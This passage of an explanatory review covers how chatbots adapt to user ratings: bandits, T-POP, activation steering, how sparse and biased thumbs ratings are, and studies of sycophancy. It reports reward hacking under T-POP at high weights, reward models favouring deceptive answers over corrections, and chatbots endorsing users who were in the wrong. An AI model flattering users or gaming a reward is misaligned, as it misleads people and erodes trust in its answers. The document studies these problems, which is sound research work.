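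A bandit can learn faster if a rating of one answer also informs its estimates for similar answers. In *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection*, Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025) represent each candidate answer by a list of numbers that captures its content and style, so a good rating for one humorous answer raises the estimates for other humorous answers. Their software can also ask the user about a feature such as "humorous tone". In experiments with answers from Llama and GPT-4o, it did at least 8.29% better than the methods they compared it with.

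### Discarding what the chatbot learned

Any of these tallies could carry over to the next session, but they don't have to. Tang and Shang (2025), in *AURA*, built a survey chatbot that starts afresh with every user. It interviews people about life at a university and chooses between five kinds of follow-up, such as asking for a specific example or simply acknowledging what the person said. For each kind, it stores an expected value, which it updates after every reply:

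new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward − old value)

For example, asking a disengaged user about a new topic starts with a value of 0.305, based on 96 earlier conversations. If the reward is only 0.1, the value falls to about 0.24. 70% of the time, the chatbot picks the kind of question with the highest value, and otherwise it picks one at random. When the session ends, the software deletes the changes, and the value returns to 0.305 for the next user. This protects privacy and keeps one user's mood from affecting another's conversation, but a returning user has to train the chatbot again.

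The reward in AURA is the change in a quality score computed from the user's replies, not a user rating. The score is weighted 20% on length, 20% on words like "I" and "we", 35% on emotional intensity and 25% on specific details. Anger counts as much as joy, so a furious reply can produce a high reward. The score measures how much users disclose, which is useful for a survey but is weak evidence of whether they like the chatbot.

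Tang and Shang tested AURA on users simulated by GPT-4o-mini, with 20 conversations of 15 exchanges for each version. The quality of replies improved by 0.076 more (on a scale from 0 to 1) with the best-supported version than with a comparison chatbot, which picked kinds of question at random in the proportions an earlier chatbot had used. This is weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.044 without a correction for testing three versions. The result also doesn't show that learning during the session caused the gain, because AURA started with values from earlier conversations and the comparison chatbot didn't use them. A fairer comparison would have given both chatbots the same starting values and switched off the updates in one.

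### Changing the choice of words

A bandit can only offer styles the developer thought of in advance. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a reward function during the conversation and uses it to influence every word. At each turn, the user sees two answers and picks the one she prefers. A small neural network learns from these choices to predict what she likes, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for annotators' comparisons.

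The network then helps choose each token. For a possible next token v, after the text y written so far, the score is

score(v) = P(v | y) + ω · r(y, v)

P is the probability the frozen language model gives a token, r is the network's estimate of how much the user would like the text with that token added, and ω is the weight given to r. For example, suppose P is 0.50 for "However" and 0.30 for "So", while r is 0.10 for "However" and 0.35 for "So". With ω = 1, the scores are 0.60 and 0.65, so the answer continues with "So".

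The chatbot generates one of the two answers by always choosing the highest-scoring token. For the other, it adds a bonus to the scores of tokens the network is uncertain about, so that the user's choice between the answers is more informative. The bonus serves the same purpose as the random draws in Thompson sampling.

If ω is too large, the chatbot can choose a token that hardly fits the sentence. Suppose a third token has a probability of 0.01 but an r of 0.45. With ω = 1 it scores 0.46 and loses. With ω = 5 it scores 2.26 and beats "So", which scores 2.05. Qu and colleagues found that results were best around ω = 1 and became worse at 2 and 5, where the answers matched the preference superficially but were of low quality. They describe this as reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose.

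T-POP was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o played the user and chose between answers based on a preference for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting ones. After 100 choices, a separate reward model scored how well the answers matched that preference. On average, T-POP scored 14.7% higher than AMULET, an earlier method that also adjusts the choice of words but doesn't learn from a user's choices. Nearly all of that advantage came from Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and the two methods were practically tied on Llama-3.1-8B.

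The table shows how quickly the Llama model adapted to a user who wanted concise answers.

| Method | Score for conciseness |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.39 |
| Preference stated in the prompt | 0.44 |
| T-POP after 5 choices | 0.56 |
| T-POP after 10 choices | 0.63 |
| T-POP once scores levelled off | 0.66 |
| AMULET | 0.67 |

T-POP looks promising because five choices would fit into a session. But its advantage over asking for concise answers depends on who judges. When GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of the unmodified model, T-POP won 94% of comparisons across all models and preferences, and prompting won about 89%. For conciseness, both won about 88%. A user who knows she wants shorter answers might do just as well by saying so once.

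Another reason for caution is that part of T-POP's measured gain probably comes from something other than the user's preferences. Qu and colleagues tested T-POP with false feedback by reversing some of the simulated user's choices at random. With 30% reversed, the score barely changed, which they take as a sign of robustness. But with half reversed, when the choices should carry almost no information about the user's taste, the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.656 for correct choices and 0.451 for an untrained network. Even with 90% reversed, it was 0.493. If the network were learning mainly from the choices, mostly reversed ones should have made the answers wordier. However, this was a single setting, and chance may have played a role.

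T-POP is also a lot of work for the user, who has to read two answers at every turn. Generating them took about 23 seconds per query, roughly twice as long as with AMULET. Replacing the choice between answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would reduce the reading, but the ratings would again be affected by the topic and the user's mood.

### Shifting the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, they are different for every prompt. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to them to push the answer in some direction:

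h ← h + d · v

Here h is the activations at some point in the model, v is the pattern for a trait such as luxury, and d is the strength. A negative d pushes towards the opposite trait, in this case a low budget.

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Steerable Chatbots* to personalise advice on presents, holidays, restaurants and recipes. To find the pattern for luxury, they had GPT-4o write answers suited to people who love luxury and to people on a budget. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart from the steered model's activations, and used the direction that separated them as v. If d is too large, the text becomes incoherent, so they kept d within a range that avoided this for each model.

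Fourteen people then tried four versions of a chatbot based on gemma-2-9b-it, each for a different task and for about five minutes. One version had no steering, and the other three set d in different ways. In the slider version, the user chose a value between −100 and 100. In the calibration version, the user first compared two or three pairs of sample answers. For example, the first pair might be at −100 and 100. If the user slightly preferred the luxurious answer, the next pair would be at 0 and 100. If they then slightly preferred the cheaper one, the range would narrow to 0 to 50, and the software would set d to 25. The learning version adjusted d during the conversation, based on how dissatisfied the user sounded in each message and which direction they asked for.

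| Version | Correlation between answers and the user's stated preferences | Users for whom d had the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.03 | No steering |
| Slider | 0.46 | 86% |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 86% |
| Learning from messages | 0.14 | 57% |

Neither ordinary chat nor the learning version had a correlation significantly different from zero. The learning version, the only one that adapted to reactions during the conversation, therefore did worst of the three steered chatbots. It had not significantly improved this model's answers in an earlier simulation either, probably because the model already responded to what the simulated user wrote.

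Only calibration received significantly higher satisfaction ratings than the ordinary chat. But only three of the 14 participants gave calibration their highest score for wanting to use it again, compared with six for the slider and five for the learning version. With so few people, these differences are only suggestive. Participants also always used the ordinary chat first, and the correlations treat each message as a separate observation even though many came from the same person.

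No one in the study gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. A thumbs-down alone could not set d, because it doesn't show which way to change it. The software would have to change d in one direction and check whether the next rating improved.

### No clear live test

It is hard to find a live trial in which a person's thumbs ratings change a chatbot's later answers to them within the same session, and perhaps none has been published. Hofer and colleagues came close, with real ratings and a real chatbot, but they adapted it from one day to the next. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study had real conversations, but set the steering by means other than thumbs ratings. *T-POP* and *AURA* adapt within a session, but to simulated users. Companies may have run such trials without publishing them.

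Simulated users make adaptation look easier than it is. When GPT-4o plays a user who prefers concise answers, it applies that preference to every topic and every pair of answers it judges. But several participants in the *Steerable Chatbots* study changed their minds during the task. One chose calibration answers that implied a tight budget, then asked the chatbot for diamond studs and designer options.

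### Taste and truth

These methods are best suited to length, tone and format, where the user is the best judge and a few ratings may be enough to learn what she likes.

Ratings can't establish in this way whether a claim is true. In the Thompson sampling example, the software estimates the probability that the user will like an answer. Replace "brief" and "detailed" with "agrees with the user" and "corrects the user", and the same seven ratings would give an 83% chance that she prefers agreement. The calculation would be correct, but it would be no evidence at all that she was right about the antibiotics. More ratings would only make the estimate of her preference more precise. (A conversation can also drift towards agreement without any ratings.)

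In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) acknowledge this limit in a related setting. Their bandit shows users pairs of answers from different language models to find the model that suits them best. In a blinded study with 51 people, it chose cheaper models than a method that ignored cost, and users' quality ratings were similar or better. But they concede that users' preferences may not reflect a model's true quality, and for high-stakes uses they suggest removing fluent but inaccurate models before users start comparing.

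The same precaution is easier to apply to a bandit over styles than to the other methods. The bandit can choose only the brief or the detailed instruction, so a developer can check in advance that both tell the model to keep important warnings. T-POP isn't limited to options checked in advance, because its network influences every word. If a user prefers uplifting answers, it may learn either to favour a kinder way of saying that the pills won't help or to leave that out. Qu and colleagues took some of their questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but they scored the answers for style and did not report whether they were still true.

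## How many ratings arrive, and whom do they represent?

Users of live chatbots rate very few answers, so a session may contain no rating to adapt to. A developer who pools ratings to retrain or evaluate a model may have millions of them, but they may still be unrepresentative because users choose which answers to rate.

### Rates in different units

Published rates are easy to mix up because some count answers, others count conversations with at least one rating, and others count people. The lowest comes from Meta, where Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Having to press and hold a message to add one probably lowers the rate.

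In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied Cider Chat, a programming assistant for Google's own developers that shows a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under every answer. They sampled 372 regular users, who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. Together, these users left only about 200 ratings on 36,000 turns.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) gives a more recent figure, from a public website where a language model reviews research papers and users can like or dislike each comment in a review. An older figure comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed the chatbot's first three months or so.

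| Product | Kind of feedback | Share of answers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Cider Chat, 2025 | Thumb | 0.6% | 2% |
| Paper-review website, 2026 | Like or dislike | 2.5% of comments | Not reported |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Thumb | About 4% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, in the WildChat collection | Written reaction | 5.7% of messages | Up to 12.8% |

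The last row is based on users' messages, not ratings. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 look for satisfaction and dissatisfaction in those messages. They defined both broadly, so a joke could count as satisfaction and a request for a revision as dissatisfaction. But GPT-4 missed about half of the dissatisfied messages that human annotators found in a small sample, so the true share may be higher.

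Sharma and colleagues, whose study of feedback barriers came up earlier, give a much lower figure for the same dataset. They write that only 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations in WildFeedback, or 3.89%, contain feedback, while Shi and colleagues' own figure is 12.8% of 148,715 conversations. Much of the difference is in the denominator. Most WildChat conversations contain a single request, and Shi and colleagues left those out because a user who never writes again can't comment on the answer. The counts differ too, since 12.8% is only about 19,000 conversations, or fewer if some contain both praise and a complaint and were counted twice. For conversations in which the user could have reacted, 12.8% is the better figure.

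Ratings also cluster in a minority of conversations. BlenderBot sent about 12 messages per conversation, so if each had an independent 4% chance of being rated, nearly 40% of conversations would contain a rating; only 19% did. This is partly because conversations vary in length, but users also differ in how often they rate, and 69% of BlenderBot's users never rated anything. An average of one rating per session can therefore mean that a few users gave several and most gave none.

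### Buttons and words lean differently

Button ratings can include as many likes as complaints, or more. On the paper-review website, likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and BlenderBot's ratings were split about evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate conversations that were notably helpful or problematic, so both extremes could be over-represented.

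Written reactions are mostly negative. In WildFeedback, GPT-4 labelled 27,711 messages as expressing dissatisfaction and 8,186 as expressing satisfaction. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of developers' follow-up messages, and found about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. Together, these reactions were roughly 13 times as common as thumbs ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) counted positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages, and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation.

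The difference makes sense because a written complaint may get the user a better answer within seconds, while written thanks get them nothing useful. Thumbs up and thumbs down take the same effort, and usually neither has a visible effect. A developer who combined thumbs with written reactions would therefore be mixing two samples with different slants, and the result would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

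### Why people say nothing

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven worked at technology companies or universities and used chatbots for demanding tasks. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly asked for everyday help. Four of those five didn't know they could give feedback.

The experienced users knew, but often didn't think giving feedback was worth the effort. Many repeated the request, started a new chat, switched to another chatbot or did the work themselves. One said they stop giving feedback once the model "gets basic things wrong more than twice".

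Sharma and colleagues sort the reasons into four barriers. The first, common ground, arises when the chatbot loses track of the goal and the user gets tired of restating it. The second, verifiability, arises when users can't easily check an answer, so they settle for a "gut check". The third, communication, arises when users know that something is wrong but can't put it into words. The fourth, informativeness, arises when feedback such as "try again" contains too little for the chatbot to act on.

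According to the interviews, some of the worst conversations produce no rating because the user has already left, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from ratings.

The same researchers then built FeedbackGPT, an interface that lets users comment on highlighted passages and asks questions when their feedback is vague. Twenty people did one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 91% of feedback messages were specific enough to act on, compared with 66% with ChatGPT, and the average message was 585 characters long rather than 242. Clarity did not improve significantly, and participants rated the resulting texts about the same with both systems.

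So a better interface can improve the feedback people write. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether they would give any, since each participant had to work with each system for at least 20 minutes. Nine of the 20 also felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, so the interface may do little to encourage users who already find clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down too much trouble.

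There is little public evidence on who the raters are. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to find out who submits feedback and why. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. But they recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and partly through a website for paid survey participants, so these figures may reflect how people were recruited more than who rates. They also raise a plausible, more general concern that people with less access to technology, or less confidence with it, are likely to be missing from the ratings, and that a model trained on those ratings would fit them less well.

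### What a few ratings can show

Suppose that a developer wants to know which of two styles users prefer. If they approve of one with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, the number of ratings needed for each style is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests when the styles are equally popular. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

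For approval rates of 60% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 ratings of each style. For 90% and 30%, it gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.36, or about 7, though the approximation is rough for such small numbers and an exact test would need a few more. The number drops so sharply because the difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator.

The next table converts these numbers into answers the chatbot has to write, counting both styles together.

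| Share of answers rated | To tell 60% from 50% | To tell 90% from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,360 answers | 280 answers |
| 0.6%, as in Cider Chat | 128,000 answers | About 2,300 answers |
| 0.1%, as with Meta's hearts | 768,000 answers | 14,000 answers |

A large company can collect 128,000 answers quickly, so it usually has enough to compare two styles across all users. A single user can't provide that many. The developers in the Google sample made about 97 requests each in nine weeks, and at that pace one developer would need more than 200 years to make 128,000 requests.

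If users rate 5% of answers, a 20-turn session produces one rating on average. If each answer has the same independent chance of being rated, 36% of such sessions contain no ratings, 38% contain one and 26% contain two or more. At Cider Chat's rate, 89% of sessions would contain no ratings. The user in the earlier Thompson sampling example had rated seven answers, which at 5% would take about 140 turns, or seven such sessions.

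These sample sizes set a stricter standard than a chatbot needs. A developer publishing a finding should want to limit false alarms to 5%, but software choosing between a brief and a detailed style only has to do better than chance, and a mistake does little harm. With ten ratings of each style, picking the one with more thumbs-up would find the 60% style about two times in three. This modest benefit is one reason to carry ratings over between sessions. Even so, collecting ten ratings of each style would take 400 turns if users rate 5% of turns.

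Retraining needs far more ratings than choosing a style. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in Meta's training set of a million examples from 0.1% to 10%, or about 100,000 hearts, so that the reward model would have enough of them to learn from. At one heart per thousand messages, that many hearts would come from roughly 100 million messages. Raising the share doesn't change which users gave the hearts or in which conversations.

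### How rated answers misrepresent the rest

Collecting more ratings fixes scarcity. It doesn't fix selection bias, which arises when the answers people rate differ systematically from the ones they don't.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,300 are good and 1,700 are bad. Users rate 1% of the good answers, always with a thumbs-up, and 9.5% of the bad ones, always with a thumbs-down. The developer receives 83 thumbs-up and about 162 thumbs-down, so only 34% of the ratings are positive even though 83% of the answers are good.

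In general, let q be the true share of good answers, and let r₊ and r₋ be the chances that a user rates a good or a bad one. Out of N answers, users give N·q·r₊ thumbs-up and N·(1 − q)·r₋ thumbs-down. N cancels out, so the positive share among the rated answers is

q·r₊ / (q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋)

If r₊ and r₋ are equal, they cancel too, and the developer sees the true share. Otherwise only their ratio matters. With q = 83% and bad answers 9.5 times as likely to get a rating, the formula gives 34% whether the developer has 245 ratings or 245 million. More ratings would make the developer more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to 83%.

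Statisticians call such ratings missing not at random, because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. The slant can also go the other way. If 75% of the thumbs are positive, then about 86% of answers are good if bad answers are twice as likely to be rated, but only 60% are if good answers are twice as likely to be rated, and the thumbs alone can't show which is the case.

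Written feedback has the same problem. WildFeedback has 3.4 dissatisfied messages for each satisfied one. That ratio depends on how many answers were bad as well as on how often dissatisfied users comment, so it doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that users are about twice as likely to comment when they are dissatisfied. If half of the answers were good, dissatisfied users were 3.4 times as likely to comment as satisfied users, but if 80% were good, they were more than 13 times as likely.

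Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report the gap between 34% and 83% for a live system they don't name. They cite a technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. They describe the 83% as "recovered", which suggests that it is the output of a correction and not an independent measurement. The ratio of 9.5 is the value that would produce this gap if nothing else contributed to it. The example shows how large the bias could be, but it is weak evidence of how large it usually is.

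### A measured gap

BlenderBot 3 provides better evidence because Xu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge samples of its messages. Three crowdworkers rated each message as good or bad, and the majority rating was used. Users who pressed thumbs-down could pick a reason, so the results separate different kinds of complaint.

| User's reaction | Messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
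|---|---|---|
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

In these counts, 48% of the thumbs ratings were positive, while the crowdworkers' judgments imply that about 82% of all messages were good. The gap is smaller than the one Morandi and Viswanathan cite, but still large.

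Selection explains less than half of the drop from 82% to 48%. The rows imply that users rated about 3.3% of good messages and 6.8% of bad ones, a ratio of 2.1. Putting that ratio into the formula lowers 82% to 68%. The remaining drop, from 68% to 48%, comes from disagreement between users and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers judged nearly half of the messages with a thumbs-down to be good, but only a tenth of those with a thumbs-up to be bad.

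The crowdworkers weren't necessarily right, since a message can look fine to an outsider and still miss what the user meant. But some of these users may have resembled the one with the cold, who pressed thumbs-down on a correct answer. For a developer who cares about accuracy, ratings like that matter more than the selection, because the formula assumes that people always give good answers a thumbs-up and bad ones a thumbs-down.

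BlenderBot 3 was a much weaker chatbot than current ones, and a safety filter flagged many messages in about a quarter of its conversations, so the percentages in the table probably don't carry over to today's products. But any company that has people judge a random sample of answers could work out the same table for its own chatbot.

### Correcting the average

Morandi and Viswanathan try to estimate the true share of good answers without judging any of them. Their method is meant for evaluating a system across many users, and it works as follows:

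1. Software converts each user's request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar requests into topics.
2. For every topic, it counts the answers, the rated answers and the thumbs-up.
3. A statistical model treats the share of good answers in each topic as unknown, along with the chances that a user rates a good or a bad one. It starts with rough expectations about the rating habits and almost none about quality.
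4. The model works out which combinations of these unknowns fit the counts, and how plausible each one is.
5. It averages the estimated quality of the topics, weighting each topic by its share of all answers and not by its share of the ratings.

The last step reweights the ratings by topic, because some topics attract more ratings than others. If half of the ratings are about programming but only a fifth of the conversations are, programming should count for a fifth. Reweighting can't correct for bias within a topic, where people may still be more likely to rate bad answers than good ones.

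The expectations in the third step are meant to deal with it. To see why the method needs them, suppose that a topic has 1,000 answers with 30 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. The following cases would all produce exactly these numbers:

| Share of good answers | Good answers rated | Bad answers rated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 8.6% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 6% | 12% | 2 |
| 80% | 3.75% | 30% | 8 |

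Two counts can't determine three unknowns, so choosing between the rows requires more information. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. Both assumptions are loose (the ratio could easily be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.6), but they make the middle row far more plausible than the last one.

### How well the correction works

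To test the method, Morandi and Viswanathan needed answers whose quality they already knew. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored every answer, and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good. The software dropped nearly half of the answers because they didn't fit any topic, leaving 10,232, of which 62.5% were good.

No users gave ratings, so a program chose which answers received one, with a different bias for each topic, and hid the rest. The researchers then varied the maximum ratio between a bad answer's chance of being rated and a good answer's.

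| Maximum ratio | Error of the raw average | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 12.9 points |

According to the abstract, the raw error across this range is 25 to 43 points, and the correction reduces it to 4 to 13. The detailed results show the same corrected error, but the raw error starts at 2.5 points, not 25. The difference matters because the correction made the estimate considerably worse when users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, since it adjusted for a bias that wasn't there.

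The correction helped a lot when the bias was strong. At a maximum ratio of 10, the raw average was 26% and the corrected estimate was 55%. A version that reweighted the topics but made no assumptions about rating habits reached only 36%. In 50 further runs with different random biases, the true share always fell within the full method's 95% credible interval.

But those ranges were about 40 points wide. In the main run, the range was 38% to 72%, which would cover both a poor chatbot and a fairly good one. That is too wide to show whether a new version was three points better than the old one.

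The test conditions also favoured the method. The program drew the chances of good answers being rated from a range of 2% to 12%, with an average of 7%, the same value on which the method's assumption was centred. About 17% of the simulated answers received a rating, compared with 0.6% in Cider Chat. Every rating matched GPT-4's score, so no correct answer got a thumbs-down, whereas BlenderBot users seem to have given correct answers a thumbs-down thousands of times.

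Morandi and Viswanathan recommend adjusting the assumptions to each product. Developers can see what share of all answers gets a thumbs-up, but not what share of *good* answers does. As a shortcut, they suggest assuming that about half of the answers are good. If 5% of all answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, then users are rating 10% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones.

They argue that this isn't circular because the assumptions are loose enough to absorb a wrong guess. That is only partly convincing. With these settings, a share of 50% always best fits the counts and assumptions together, whatever the real quality. The topics and loose assumptions allow some movement, but the estimate will still be pulled towards the starting guess. This did limited harm in the test, where the true share was 62.5%, but it could do much more for a chatbot with 83% good answers.

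As a better safeguard, the paper suggests having people judge a small set of answers and comparing the result with the estimate. If the developer chooses those answers at random, the set may make the correction unnecessary. With 400 judged answers and a true share of 62.5%, the 95% range would be less than 10 points wide, compared with about 40 points from the roughly 1,700 simulated ratings. However, someone has to read the conversations, which costs money and raises privacy concerns.

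Raw ratings may be good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot. As long as users remain the same number of times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, the version with more good answers also gets a higher share of thumbs-up. If they are 9.5 times as likely, an improvement from 83% to 85% good answers would raise that share from 34% to 37%. The comparison fails if the new version changes people's rating habits, for example because its friendlier tone makes satisfied users more likely to leave a rating.

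### Why it can't repair a single session

The correction works on averages. If users rate too few of the good answers about cooking, it can adjust the estimate for that topic without identifying which unrated answers were good. But adapting a chatbot within a session requires determining whether a particular unrated answer was good for a particular person.

Silence tells it almost nothing. Return to the example in which 83% of answers are good and users rate 1% of the good ones and 9.5% of the bad ones. When an answer gets no rating, the probability that it was good becomes

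0.83 × 0.99 / (0.83 × 0.99 + 0.17 × 0.905) ≈ 84%

The missing rating gives the chatbot almost no information, even though this example has a strong bias and the calculation uses the exact rating chances. In a real session, those chances would be unknown. Some users press thumbs-down at every small mistake, and others have never noticed the buttons. Estimating one person's habits would take many ratings from that person, but most sessions contain fewer than two.

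The chatbot can start from what other users prefer on average, such as a style that most people like for cooking questions. If the user with the cold then presses thumbs-down once in 20 turns, the chatbot has only one rating from her, and reweighting the ratings can't show what she disliked about that answer.

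## Do people rate agreeable answers above accurate ones?

People sometimes rate agreeable answers above accurate ones, mainly when they can't tell that the agreeable answer is wrong. The evidence is about the raters, so it matters both for adapting a chatbot within a session and for retraining it.

### Annotators' choices

The oldest evidence comes from paid annotators, whose comparisons developers use for retraining. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the answer they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature influenced the choice:

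P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …))

For each feature, φ is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α is large if the feature strongly influenced the annotators.

No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. Suppose agreement and truthfulness each added the full 6 points (an α of about 0.24). An answer that falsely agreed with the user would then tie with one that truthfully disagreed, and another feature, such as a friendlier tone, could decide between them.

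The analysis doesn't separate users who were wrong from users who were right, so some of the reward for agreement was deserved. It also relies on GPT-4 to judge which answer was more truthful. Still, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate test set, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Sharma and colleagues then tested directly whether people prefer agreement to truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "climate change is a hoax" and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph refuting it and 4,096 deceptive paragraphs defending it, from which a reward model picked the best. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They usually preferred the truthful paragraph, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

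It is hard to say whether real users would choose the accurate answer more or less often than the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers did not hold the false belief themselves, so accepting a correction did not mean admitting they were wrong. Someone who does hold the belief might choose agreement more often. But the deceptive paragraphs were the most persuasive of thousands, and an ordinary chatbot's agreement would usually be less convincing.

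The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human comparisons, made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the deceptive paragraph above the refutation 45% of the time. When the correction was a single sentence with no explanation, such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the deceptive paragraph higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. A chatbot's score can therefore depend heavily on how it corrects someone.

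Those errors add up when a developer uses the reward model to select answers. In another test, a model instructed to mislead wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time.

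Some forms of sycophancy, such as giving more positive feedback on arguments the user liked, became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human preferences were probably not the only cause.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer they could look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots take the user's side on such questions, and what people think of chatbots that do.

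They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, which are now fairly old. They used a language model to classify whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Kind of request | Number | Human answers endorsing the user | Models' answers endorsing the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher |
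| Reddit posts whose author readers judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | Not compared | 47% |

(The paper labels its results for general advice with the difference from 39%, so "48% higher" probably means 48 percentage points, or about 87%. The abstract gives the difference as 49%.)

The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because Cheng and colleagues selected posts that readers had condemned, so any model that ever disagreed with those readers would look more lenient. But disagreeing in half the cases is a lot, and the result held up when the researchers used online crowdworkers' judgments instead.

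Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured how people reacted. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the chatbot took their side.

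| Outcome | Imagined conflict, with tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, with stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
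| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise. A developer who saw only the first four rows would conclude that the agreeable chatbot was better. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of them apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement.

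A friendlier tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings. The first experiment compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones, and people preferred the replies that took their side in either style. This suggests that a kinder correction will still earn fewer thumbs-up than agreement. Other changes in wording may help, since an earlier reward model scored corrections higher when they included an explanation.

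In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. That belief raised the quality rating by 0.64, while taking the participant's side raised it by 0.90. Participants who knew the reply came from an AI were more sceptical of it, but its agreement influenced them just as much as it influenced the others.

Everyone in these experiments had to give a rating on a seven-point scale, so the results don't translate directly into thumbs-up rates, but a rough conversion is possible for the live chats. The reported margin of error implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference of 0.46 points is about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve and half the people who talked to the critical chatbot would have pressed thumbs-up, about 63% of those who talked to the agreeable one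 would have.

The live chats are the most realistic part of the study, but they are weaker evidence about undeserved agreement because nobody knew who had been at fault in those conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the agreeable chatbot deserved its higher rating. The imagined conflicts don't have this problem, since a large group of readers had already judged the person in the participant's position to be in the wrong.

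### Does agreement help, or does criticism hurt?

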